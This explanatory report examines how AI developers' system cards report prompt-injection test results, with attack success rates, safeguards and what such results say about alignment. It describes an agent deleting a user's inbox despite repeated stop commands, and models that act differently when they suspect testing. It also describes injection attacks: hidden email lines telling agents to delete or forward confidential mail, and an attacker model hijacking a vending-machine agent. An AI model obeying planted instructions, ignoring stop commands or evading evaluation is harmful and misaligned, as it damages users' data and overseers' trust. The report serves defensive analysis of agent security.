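# How AI developers' system cards present prompt-injection results, and what those results say about alignment

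## What is prompt injection, and why does it appear in a system card?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in the material an AI model reads. The attack succeeds if the model then does what the attacker wants. It matters most for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, such as browsing the web, sorting email, or writing and running code. Companies that build agents test how often these attacks succeed and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report tests of its abilities, safety and safeguards. System cards often also report on alignment, the degree to which a model's own aims and conduct match what its developers and users legitimately intend. It is an open question how far resistance to prompt injection is evidence of alignment. The answer matters for trust, because a developer that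 presents results as safety progress when they do not show it is safety-washing.

### How an agent reads and acts

An agent repeatedly looks at the state of a program and picks an action. Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, is a simple example. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model interprets screenshots and uses a cursor and keyboard. If a user wants a pair of shoes, the model finds the search box in the screenshot, types a query, gets a screenshot of the results and decides where to click next. Instead of using screenshots, many other agents request actions through tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "send this message". Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

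Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. The model's input contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails. A person would see at once that these come from different parties and carry different authority, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, attributes the vulnerability to trusted and untrusted material entering a single stream with nothing at the source to separate them. Developers can put markers around outside text to label it as data, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such labels.

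Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what the visitor typed, so the database never reads the visitor's entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no separate channels for commands and data. David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do when someone confuses it. On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was more hopeful when it introduced Claude Opus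 4.5, but its stated aim was agents without "significant" injection risk, which still allows some risk.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it comes across would not work either. A user who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the installation guide, and agent developers rely on the model to read tool descriptions and add-on instructions. A robust agent therefore has to judge whose instructions to follow, and on what matters.

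In David C's example, a recruitment tool scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the tool and only writes something that the tool will later read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is what "prompt injection" means from here on. OpenAI also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the developer or the system.

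### Three ways to lose an inbox

Return to the agent and the inbox. The emails are gone, and there are three quite different stories about why.

Case A is an example of prompt injection, in which a hidden line in an email told the agent to delete everything and the agent obeyed. Anthropic produced a real instance in 2025 while testing its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The testers planted an email that posed as a message from an employer and claimed that emails had to be deleted for security reasons. Without the new defences, Claude deleted the user's emails and did not ask first. In an example from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 announcement, white text on a white background tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent does so and then drafts the replies the user wanted, so the user sees nothing wrong.

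In case B, nobody told the agent to delete anything. The emails were ordinary, the user wanted a summary, and the agent judged that clearing the inbox would be useful. This is own-initiative misbehaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised action that no attacker asked for. The closest well-known incident happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it race through her inbox deleting messages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes as the compression of a long session once the model's working memory fills up. She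 had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. The incident is weak evidence about the agent's aims, since a forgotten instruction would explain most of it. But there was no attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented the deletions.

In case C, the harmful request comes from the user. Suppose the user has got into a colleague's account and asks the agent to delete the emails that document a complaint, and the agent follows its user's instructions. This is misuse, and the agent should refuse.

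An agent that ignored every instruction in every email would avoid the failure in case A but could still fail in cases B and C. Some protections work in more than one case. Operator asks for confirmation before many consequential actions. In one example from its system card, it is asked to delete all the emails under a particular label, and it selects them, then asks whether to go ahead. A reliable confirmation step would stop the deletion in cases A and B, but not in case C, where the user would approve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach furthest, proposing controls at the point where the agent acts. These are meant to block a forbidden action whether it results from outside manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. The cause hardly matters for protecting the inbox, but it matters a great deal for understanding what the model is like.

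### Who writes system cards, and what the law asks for

The system card grew out of the model card, a short fact sheet that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for reporting what a model is for and how well it performs. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 made the longer form familiar. The developer writes the card and usually runs most of the tests in it. Anthropic publishes one with each model release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's own welfare.

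That document's chapter on agentic safety covers prompt injection (case A) and misuse of agents (case C). A separate alignment assessment covers misbehaviour the model starts on its own (case B). It also examines whether the model knowingly cooperates with misuse, so case C appears in both.

Developers began covering prompt injection in system cards when their products began to take actions for users. The introduction to Operator's card lists it among the risks that computer use adds. Anthropic had practical reasons for covering it in 2026. One malicious text on a public webpage can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. An agent that can both read private data and take actions also gives the attacker a way to steal that data. An Anthropic help page calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. Customers can use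 the results when deciding whether to connect an agent to their email.

The law gives a weaker reason. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, and it took effect at the start of 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

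The law's thresholds are high. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in one of a few specified ways. A hijacked agent might conceivably do that through a cyberattack, but deleting everything in a user's inbox would fall far short. The section on transparency reports does not mention prompt injection, and its ban on materially false or misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk and the developer's own risk framework. A developer that publishes detailed injection results for a browser agent is therefore mostly going beyond what California requires.

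European rules call for more detail, but mainly in reports to the regulator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply in other ways. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include all test results relevant to systemic risk, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Code lists computer use among the capabilities that may create such risk. Developers must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic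 risk.

### The vocabulary of the tests

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and it can be much higher. In one coding test of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

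In a hypothetical test with 100 attempts at each of ten inbox scenarios, 20 successes among the 1,000 attempts give an attack success rate of 2%. The scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios with at least one success, would be 10% if all 20 fell in one scenario and 100% if each scenario had two.

Some cards report success within k attempts, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, this would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, ten attempts would give about 18% and a hundred about 87%. Real attempts rarely all have the same independent chance of success. In the version of the made-up test with a single weak scenario, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 89% of the time in that scenario and never in the other nine, for an average of about 9% rather than 18%. So readers can't reliably calculate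 success within k attempts from the attack success rate alone.

The kind of attack matters as much as the way of counting. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. Operator's card reports a static test of 31 scenarios to which earlier versions of the model had been vulnerable. Static tests are easy to repeat, but they can become saturated, which means that models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic considers most public injection tests saturated for its models. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that improves its attacks in response to how the target behaves. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with such a program, which tried and combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment.

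Cards may give results with or without safeguards, which are protections outside the model. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to check incoming material for possible injected instructions before the model acts on it. An optional "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Operator had a monitor that paused the agent when it detected a possible injection on screen. In some systems, an older fallback model answers blocked requests in place of the newer one. Apart from these safeguards, Anthropic also trains the model itself by showing it injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing to comply. A low attack success rate with safeguards on describes the whole product and doesn't show how much the model contributed.

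### Two senses of "alignment"

In the narrow sense, alignment is about whether a model pursues goals of its own that its developers and users did not intend, perhaps while hiding them. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5 stays fairly close to this sense. It covers hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, attempts to conceal dangerous abilities and willingness to undermine safeguards, but also flattery of users and cooperation with misuse.

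In the broad sense of alignment, any harmful departure from what the user or developer legitimately wanted is a failure, even an honest mistake. OpenAI's Operator card uses the word this way. It sorts risks by who might be "misaligned": the user who requests a harmful task (case C), the model that makes a harmful mistake (case B), or the hostile website (case A). The model's mistakes in that card include emailing the wrong recipient and ordering the wrong food item. OpenAI's card for the next version of Operator also describes such mistakes as actions "misaligned with the user's intent".

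Dentosal, commenting on the forum LessWrong, understood calling a user or a website misaligned but questioned using the word for a model that had made a mistake. To someone using the word in its narrow sense, a wrong lunch order is not evidence about the model's goals. Case B would count as misalignment in that sense only if the deletion came from an aim of the agent's own rather than a memory lapse like the one Yue described.

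Case A is harder to classify, and the Operator card classifies it in two ways. The card opens with a scheme that attributes prompt injection to a misaligned website. A few pages later, it introduces prompt injection as the final category of model mistakes, which under the same scheme makes the model the misaligned party.

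## What do Anthropic's system cards measure and report?

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests measure whether an agent did what a planted instruction told it to do, which Anthropic can check without settling whether a hijacked agent is misaligned. Anthropic has published results for its browser extension since August 2025, at first in announcements, and its later system cards report tests of browser agents in much more detail. Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but Anthropic has also changed the tests several times, so a lower rate in a newer card doesn't always mean a more resistant model.

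### The browser extension in 2025

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome as a limited preview in August 2025. The announcement described 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the extension had no mitigations, and 11.2% of the time with the mitigations Anthropic built for the preview. The deleted inbox in case A is from this testing.

In November, Anthropic reported that roughly 1% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with a new set of safeguards switched on. Anthropic's chart shows an exact rate of 1.4%, and 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on its own. These rates aren't directly comparable with the August figure of one attack in four, because Anthropic used a different test in November, with its adaptive attacker.

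The same chart covers three other models, and comparing them shows that most of the improvement for users of the extension in November 2025 came from the safeguards rather than the model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released earlier that autumn, and about two-fifths less often on Opus 4.5. The new safeguards reduced the success rate by between 80% and 86% on all four models. With them, even the older Sonnet 4 had a rate of only 2.0%, a quarter of the rate for Opus 4.5 without them.

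Anthropic also ran the adaptive attacker against the extension's original safeguards from August. In the August test, the safeguards had cut successful attacks by more than half. Against the adaptive attacker, they cut them by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 (from 13.8% to 10.7%) and by a twentieth for Opus 4.5 (from 8.0% to 7.6%), probably because an attacker who can keep trying new combinations will find gaps that a prepared list of attacks misses.

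Anthropic calculated all of these rates as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered, so an attempt didn't count as a successful defence if the agent never opened the poisoned page.

### Opus 4.6 and the gap between surfaces

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, reports prompt-injection results separately for each surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works. According to VentureBeat, no attack in a constrained coding environment succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

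Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the February test had the same design, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without safeguards. That would also explain why the rate without safeguards was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario.

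In a coding test that Anthropic published in July, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of attempts with thinking on. No attacks had succeeded in the earlier coding test, and someone who saw only that result could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had solved prompt injection.

### The browser test, step by step

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 contains the clearest results for browser agents. Anthropic begins with 129 environments, each containing web content with a planted attack. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, supplied the attacks. Anthropic keeps the environments out of the model's training, so the model can't have learned the right response to a particular page.

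The model then works inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office tasks to an agent, and sees the attack either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Anthropic deals with the counting problem from 2025 differently here. It selects environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so no attempt counts as safe merely because the agent went elsewhere.

After each run, a program inside the environment checks whether the injection succeeded, so nobody has to judge this from the agent's reply. If the injection was meant to make the agent send a file to a stranger, for example, the program could check whether the file was sent. The attacker gets ten attempts at each environment, or 1,290 in all, and Anthropic runs the test twice, once without safeguards and once with auto mode.

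The table gives results with thinking on. The models come from different classes. Sonnet is smaller and cheaper than Opus, and Anthropic releases the class above Opus in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, for vetted users, has looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
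|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, the smallest of these models was also the most resistant. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, a less capable model. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Even so, almost a third of the browser attacks on it succeeded when it had no safeguards.

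The first column shows about four times as many successful attempts against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. When an attack on Opus 5 worked at all, it worked on average in more than four of the ten attempts. Attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 mostly worked only once. An attacker with a single try would therefore be more likely to succeed against Opus 5, but one with ten tries would be almost as likely to succeed against Sonnet 5.

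Extended thinking did not reliably make attacks less successful. Browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it. In the coding test, the rates were 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without it. Anthropic does not explain why the effect reversed, and the reversal is a reason to distrust any single rate reported without the model's settings.

### What auto mode adds

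Auto mode combines the input probes with the action classifier, and the two act at different moments. If an email contains hidden instructions to forward private messages, the probes can flag them when the email arrives as a tool result. If the probes miss them and the model obeys, the classifier can block the model's request to call the tool that sends email.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, but the benefit depends on how independent they are. If the probes missed one attack in ten, the classifier missed one dangerous action in ten, and these misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. An attack that reads like a routine business request might get past both. The layers do at least examine different things, since the probes check what arrives and the classifier checks what the agent is about to do.

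In the browser test, auto mode reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to a single success in 1,290 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent, but according to the system card, that rate holds only with auto mode on. This condition matters because Mythos 5 also had a rate of zero with auto mode, yet without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5.

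A score of zero can't rule out a small remaining risk. If attackers could beat the full product in 2% of all environments like these, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. Anthropic also curated these environments, so they aren't a random sample of the web.

Anthropic runs the input probes in Cowork at all times and switched them off only to measure the model by itself. A Cowork user who leaves auto mode off therefore has the probes but not the classifier. Anthropic gives no browser rate for that combination, but the rate presumably lies between the table's two columns, which for Mythos 5 means between 0% and 29.7%.

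### Computer use

The computer-use results give some idea of what the probes do without the classifier. In this test the model operates a graphical interface directly, and the attacker is Shade, a program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and human input. Gray Swan optimises Shade on the same 14 scenarios used in the test, and Shade gets 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 in total.

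Attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded on 7.14% of attempts without safeguards and 5.11% with the probes on, though the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8. The probes reduced the attack success rate proportionally more for Mythos 5, from 0.82% to 0.46%, and for Sonnet 5, from 2.25% to 1.46%. Their effect was much smaller than that of auto mode in the browser for all three models. The attacks were different, so this doesn't prove that the classifier caused most of the reduction in the browser, but it does suggest that users shouldn't expect the probes alone to bring the rate to zero.

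Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800 attempts. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. In the other 13 scenarios, it failed on all 2,600 attempts. If the February test of Opus 4.6 did have 14 scenarios, the number that an attacker could eventually break fell from 11 to 1 in less than six months. Changes in the attacker between the two tests may explain part of that drop, but a drop this large would be hard to explain if the models had not improved.

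Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, can't rehearse against it, and risks detection with repeated attempts. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but a weaker one about an attack on the public, because the attacker gets a new attempt whenever another agent reads a poisoned webpage. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack worked 0.07% of the time, the attacker would hijack 70 of them without trying any victim twice.

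### The smaller browser test of September 2026

The 0.07% in that example comes from the card Anthropic published on 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, with or without the probes. Anthropic retested Opus 5 at the same time and got 0.18%, or five successes, down from 0.54% in the July card. It regards the difference between two successes and five as noise.

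In September, Anthropic replaced the 129 browser environments with a set of 110 and gave more detail about the attacks, which it had generated by testing Opus 4.7 and then used against newer models. Anthropic had called its browser test adaptive in July, but for a model like Fable 5.1 the September version is closer to static, since nobody adjusted the attacks to that model's weaknesses. A newer model might resist attacks designed for Opus 4.7 and still be vulnerable to attacks tailored to its own weaknesses.

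Without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of the 110 scenarios. That was a clear improvement on its predecessor Fable 5 (6.04%) but no better than Opus 5 (2.09%), and the rate for Sonnet 5 was again much lower (0.28%). Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came after a safeguard had passed the session to a fallback model.

Attack success rates from different system cards aren't directly comparable, because the tests can change between cards. In July, browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time. In September, the rate for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, was 6.04%. The change of environments and attacks probably explains the drop, since Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had lower rates on the new test than on the old one. Some of Fable 5's requests went to Opus 4.8, but this is unlikely to explain the drop because Opus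 4.8 had done even worse than Mythos 5 in July.

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One succeeded against Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. In the July test, too, attacks succeeded under auto mode only against Opus 4.8. These cases are too few to establish much, but they suggest that a model's own resistance still helps when all the safeguards are running. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

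### The 5.5 and 5.2 models

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September. In the system card's summary, Anthropic reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that users paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text in user messages among the model's differences from Opus 5.

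An employee copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it. The email contains a line that the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, wrote for the agent. The model receives that line as part of the user's own message, which normally carries the user's authority, so the line could realistically compromise the employee's inbox.

The regression can coexist with better injection scores because Anthropic, in the Opus 5 card, defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. Pasted text isn't a tool result, so a test built on that definition would miss it. The input probes might miss it too, since Anthropic describes them as inspecting tool results. For the employee, though, the outcome would be the same as in case A, with the agent following instructions in a third party's text.

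When working as an agent without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious user requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. This is a weakness in case C, although the same model matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of case A.

Haiku 5.5, the budget model that followed in October, has nearly the opposite profile. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5 and more than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. It largely matched Anthropic's frontier models at resisting prompt injection by adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, which was also Opus 4.6's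 weak area eight months earlier.

Anthropic's newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The September rates are for an earlier model and shouldn't be treated as rates for these two. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 still answers in its place, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A Fable 5.2 user can therefore still get an answer from the model that had the worst browser results in July. This should happen less often than before, because Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1.

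Both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic was describing its safety testing in general, but in an injection test, a model might resist a staged webpage because it recognises the test, then treat a real one differently.

### What Anthropic discloses and what it leaves out

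Most of the criticisms above are possible only because Anthropic publishes so much. When VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 with material from OpenAI, Google and Meta, Anthropic was the only one of the four to show how an attacker's success grows over repeated attempts. It also reported results for four surfaces: tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. Anthropic reports rates with and without safeguards side by side. It could have made Mythos 5 look better by publishing only the 0% rate, but it also published the 29.7% rate.

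Anthropic also publishes results that are unfavorable to its newer models. Both the July and September cards state that Sonnet 5 remains the strongest model in the browser test without safeguards. The September card includes a new coding test in which a stronger version of Shade succeeded in nearly every scenario, and it corrects earlier figures that Gray Swan had produced with the wrong thinking setting. The card's opening summary reports the regression in Opus 5.5.

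The injection sections of the July and September cards don't report how often the probes and the classifier interrupt legitimate work. A safeguard that blocked every action would also score 0%, so users can't judge from the attack success rate alone whether auto mode is worth using. The browser test is also internal, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's choice of environments.

Earlier cards included one check that Anthropic controlled less tightly, a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the model's card came out in July, and Anthropic promised to add the results later. The injection section of the September card has no bounty results for Fable 5.1.

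## What do OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI measure and report?

OpenAI has published prompt-injection results since it released its first computer-using agent, but it has replaced its tests several times and has switched more than once between scales where a high score is good and scales where it is bad. Its newest scores are close to perfect, but the tests used an attacker that OpenAI also used to train its models, and OpenAI doesn't state whether safeguards were on. Google, Meta and xAI have published much less about how well particular models resist injection.

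### Operator and ChatGPT agent in 2025

OpenAI ran Operator's static test of 31 scenarios on three versions of the agent. The agent was susceptible in 62% of cases without mitigations, 47% with cautionary instructions added, and 23% with the final model. OpenAI tested the monitor separately on 77 injection attempts, and it caught 99% of them. Readers could therefore see that the product relied heavily on the monitor. OpenAI had collected the 77 attempts against an earlier, unprotected version of the model, so they were presumably not designed to get past a monitor.

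Two other protections depended on the user. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked the user for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

These protections fail in different ways. The model decides when to ask for confirmation, so an email that gets it to delete the inbox might also get it to skip the confirmation. Watch mode runs outside the model, so an injection can't stop it from pausing, but it helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. A user might easily miss one forwarded email among twenty legitimate actions.

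ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with other tools, including connections to users' apps. OpenAI kept confirmations and watch mode. It now reported the share of injection attacks that the agent resisted, so a higher score was better, unlike in Operator's test. The agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions than at resisting attempts to extract a user's data, which are more worrying for users who have connected their email.

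### Connectors and function calling

OpenAI used two prompt-injection tests for its GPT-5 models, both scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The "Connectors" test covers tools that link the model to an outside app, such as an email account or a file store. It places a known attack in the tool's output, designed to override the instructions of the user, developer or system. The "Search and Function-Calling" test has largely the same format but uses stronger attacks.

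OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) gives the scores for seven models. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, Terra a lower-cost version, and Luna the fastest and cheapest.

| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | no score |
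| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

OpenAI takes the comparison scores from recent versions of the older models, so they may differ from the scores in those models' own cards.

By GPT-5.4, the Connectors test was no longer useful for comparing models. A perfect score on it was also weak evidence of safety, since Sol scored 1.000 on it but only 0.910 against stronger attacks. The second column is better evidence of progress, because the score rose with each model for which OpenAI reported one and could still rise further. However, both tests use known attacks, which a model can learn to recognise without getting much better at handling new ones.

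### An attacker trained by self-play

Human testers can invent new attacks, but they are slow and can't produce enough examples to train a model on. OpenAI therefore trained another model to invent attacks. *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, describes how this attacker was trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other.

GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defender models in simulated tasks. For each task, OpenAI specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. Training rewards it for causing a genuine failure and rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders get better, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

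Rewarding the defenders for completing the task keeps them from succeeding by ignoring every email. OpenAI also tested the resulting models for unnecessary refusals and found that their ordinary capabilities had not declined.

There is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI recreated a red-teaming challenge from Dziemian and colleagues (2025), with scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training, and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. These are rates per scenario, so they can't be compared with the much lower rates per attempt that OpenAI reports elsewhere.

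GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a close simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. On the real machine, it then got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't rehearse against a victim's setup. This attack shows how much rehearsal can help when attackers have a good copy of the setup, as they may for a widely sold product.

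After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red itself internal.

### What GPT-Red found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. The tests cover direct and indirect injection, and the attacker controls a single message in each test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. For indirect attacks, the success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

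The direct rate is more impressive but has little to do with a hijacked inbox. In a direct attack, the user might try to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing a discount code that its developer told it to keep secret. In the inbox example, the user is the victim of an attacker who sent them an email. Only the indirect rate covers that kind of attack, and for Sol it was about 75 times as high as the direct rate.

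The indirect results also rank the three models differently from the function-calling test. Luna was the weakest in that test but the strongest against GPT-Red. Sol, the most capable model, was the weakest against GPT-Red, though the differences are fairly small. Someone choosing between these models for an email agent would choose differently depending on which test they read.

OpenAI calculates the rate by dividing the number of successful attackers by the total number of queries to the defender. GPT-Red learns from failed attempts, so failures that lead to a success still add to the denominator. A rate of 3.77% could mean that GPT-Red broke every scenario on about its 27th query, or that it had one query per scenario and broke about one scenario in 27. A patient attacker would break every scenario in the first case, while the model in the second case would usually be safe. Reporting the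 share of scenarios broken, or the success rate within k attempts, would distinguish the two cases.

TechRepublic points out that these percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a real product, which also depends on what the agent has permission to do. GPT-Red is probably a much better attacker than most people who plant instructions on webpages. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may be less prepared for an attacker with a different style. OpenAI tested GPT-Red's attacks in environments it had kept out of training. This checks whether the model had memorised particular tasks, but not whether it had learned the habits of one attacker.

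Three days after adding these results, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. The card for this update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives only one injection score for the new Sol, 1.000 on Connectors. OpenAI still describes the stronger search and function-calling attacks, but the table has no row for them. The table also has no column for Luna, although OpenAI states that both models performed on a par with earlier ones.

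OpenAI may not have run the harder tests on these versions. It tested them at their lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way. But someone who reads only the ChatGPT card will see a perfect score on a test that no longer distinguishes between OpenAI's models. The older version of Sol, which OpenAI still uses in its coding and work products, failed on nearly 4% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

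### GPT-6 Astra and its siblings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) centres its prompt-injection results on GPT-Red. Robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which also scored 99.99% against direct attacks. These figures measure defender success, whereas OpenAI previously reported attack success. Sol's 96.23% is therefore the same result as the 3.77% attack success rate from August. Astra's equivalent rate is 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction between two models released within a few months of each other.

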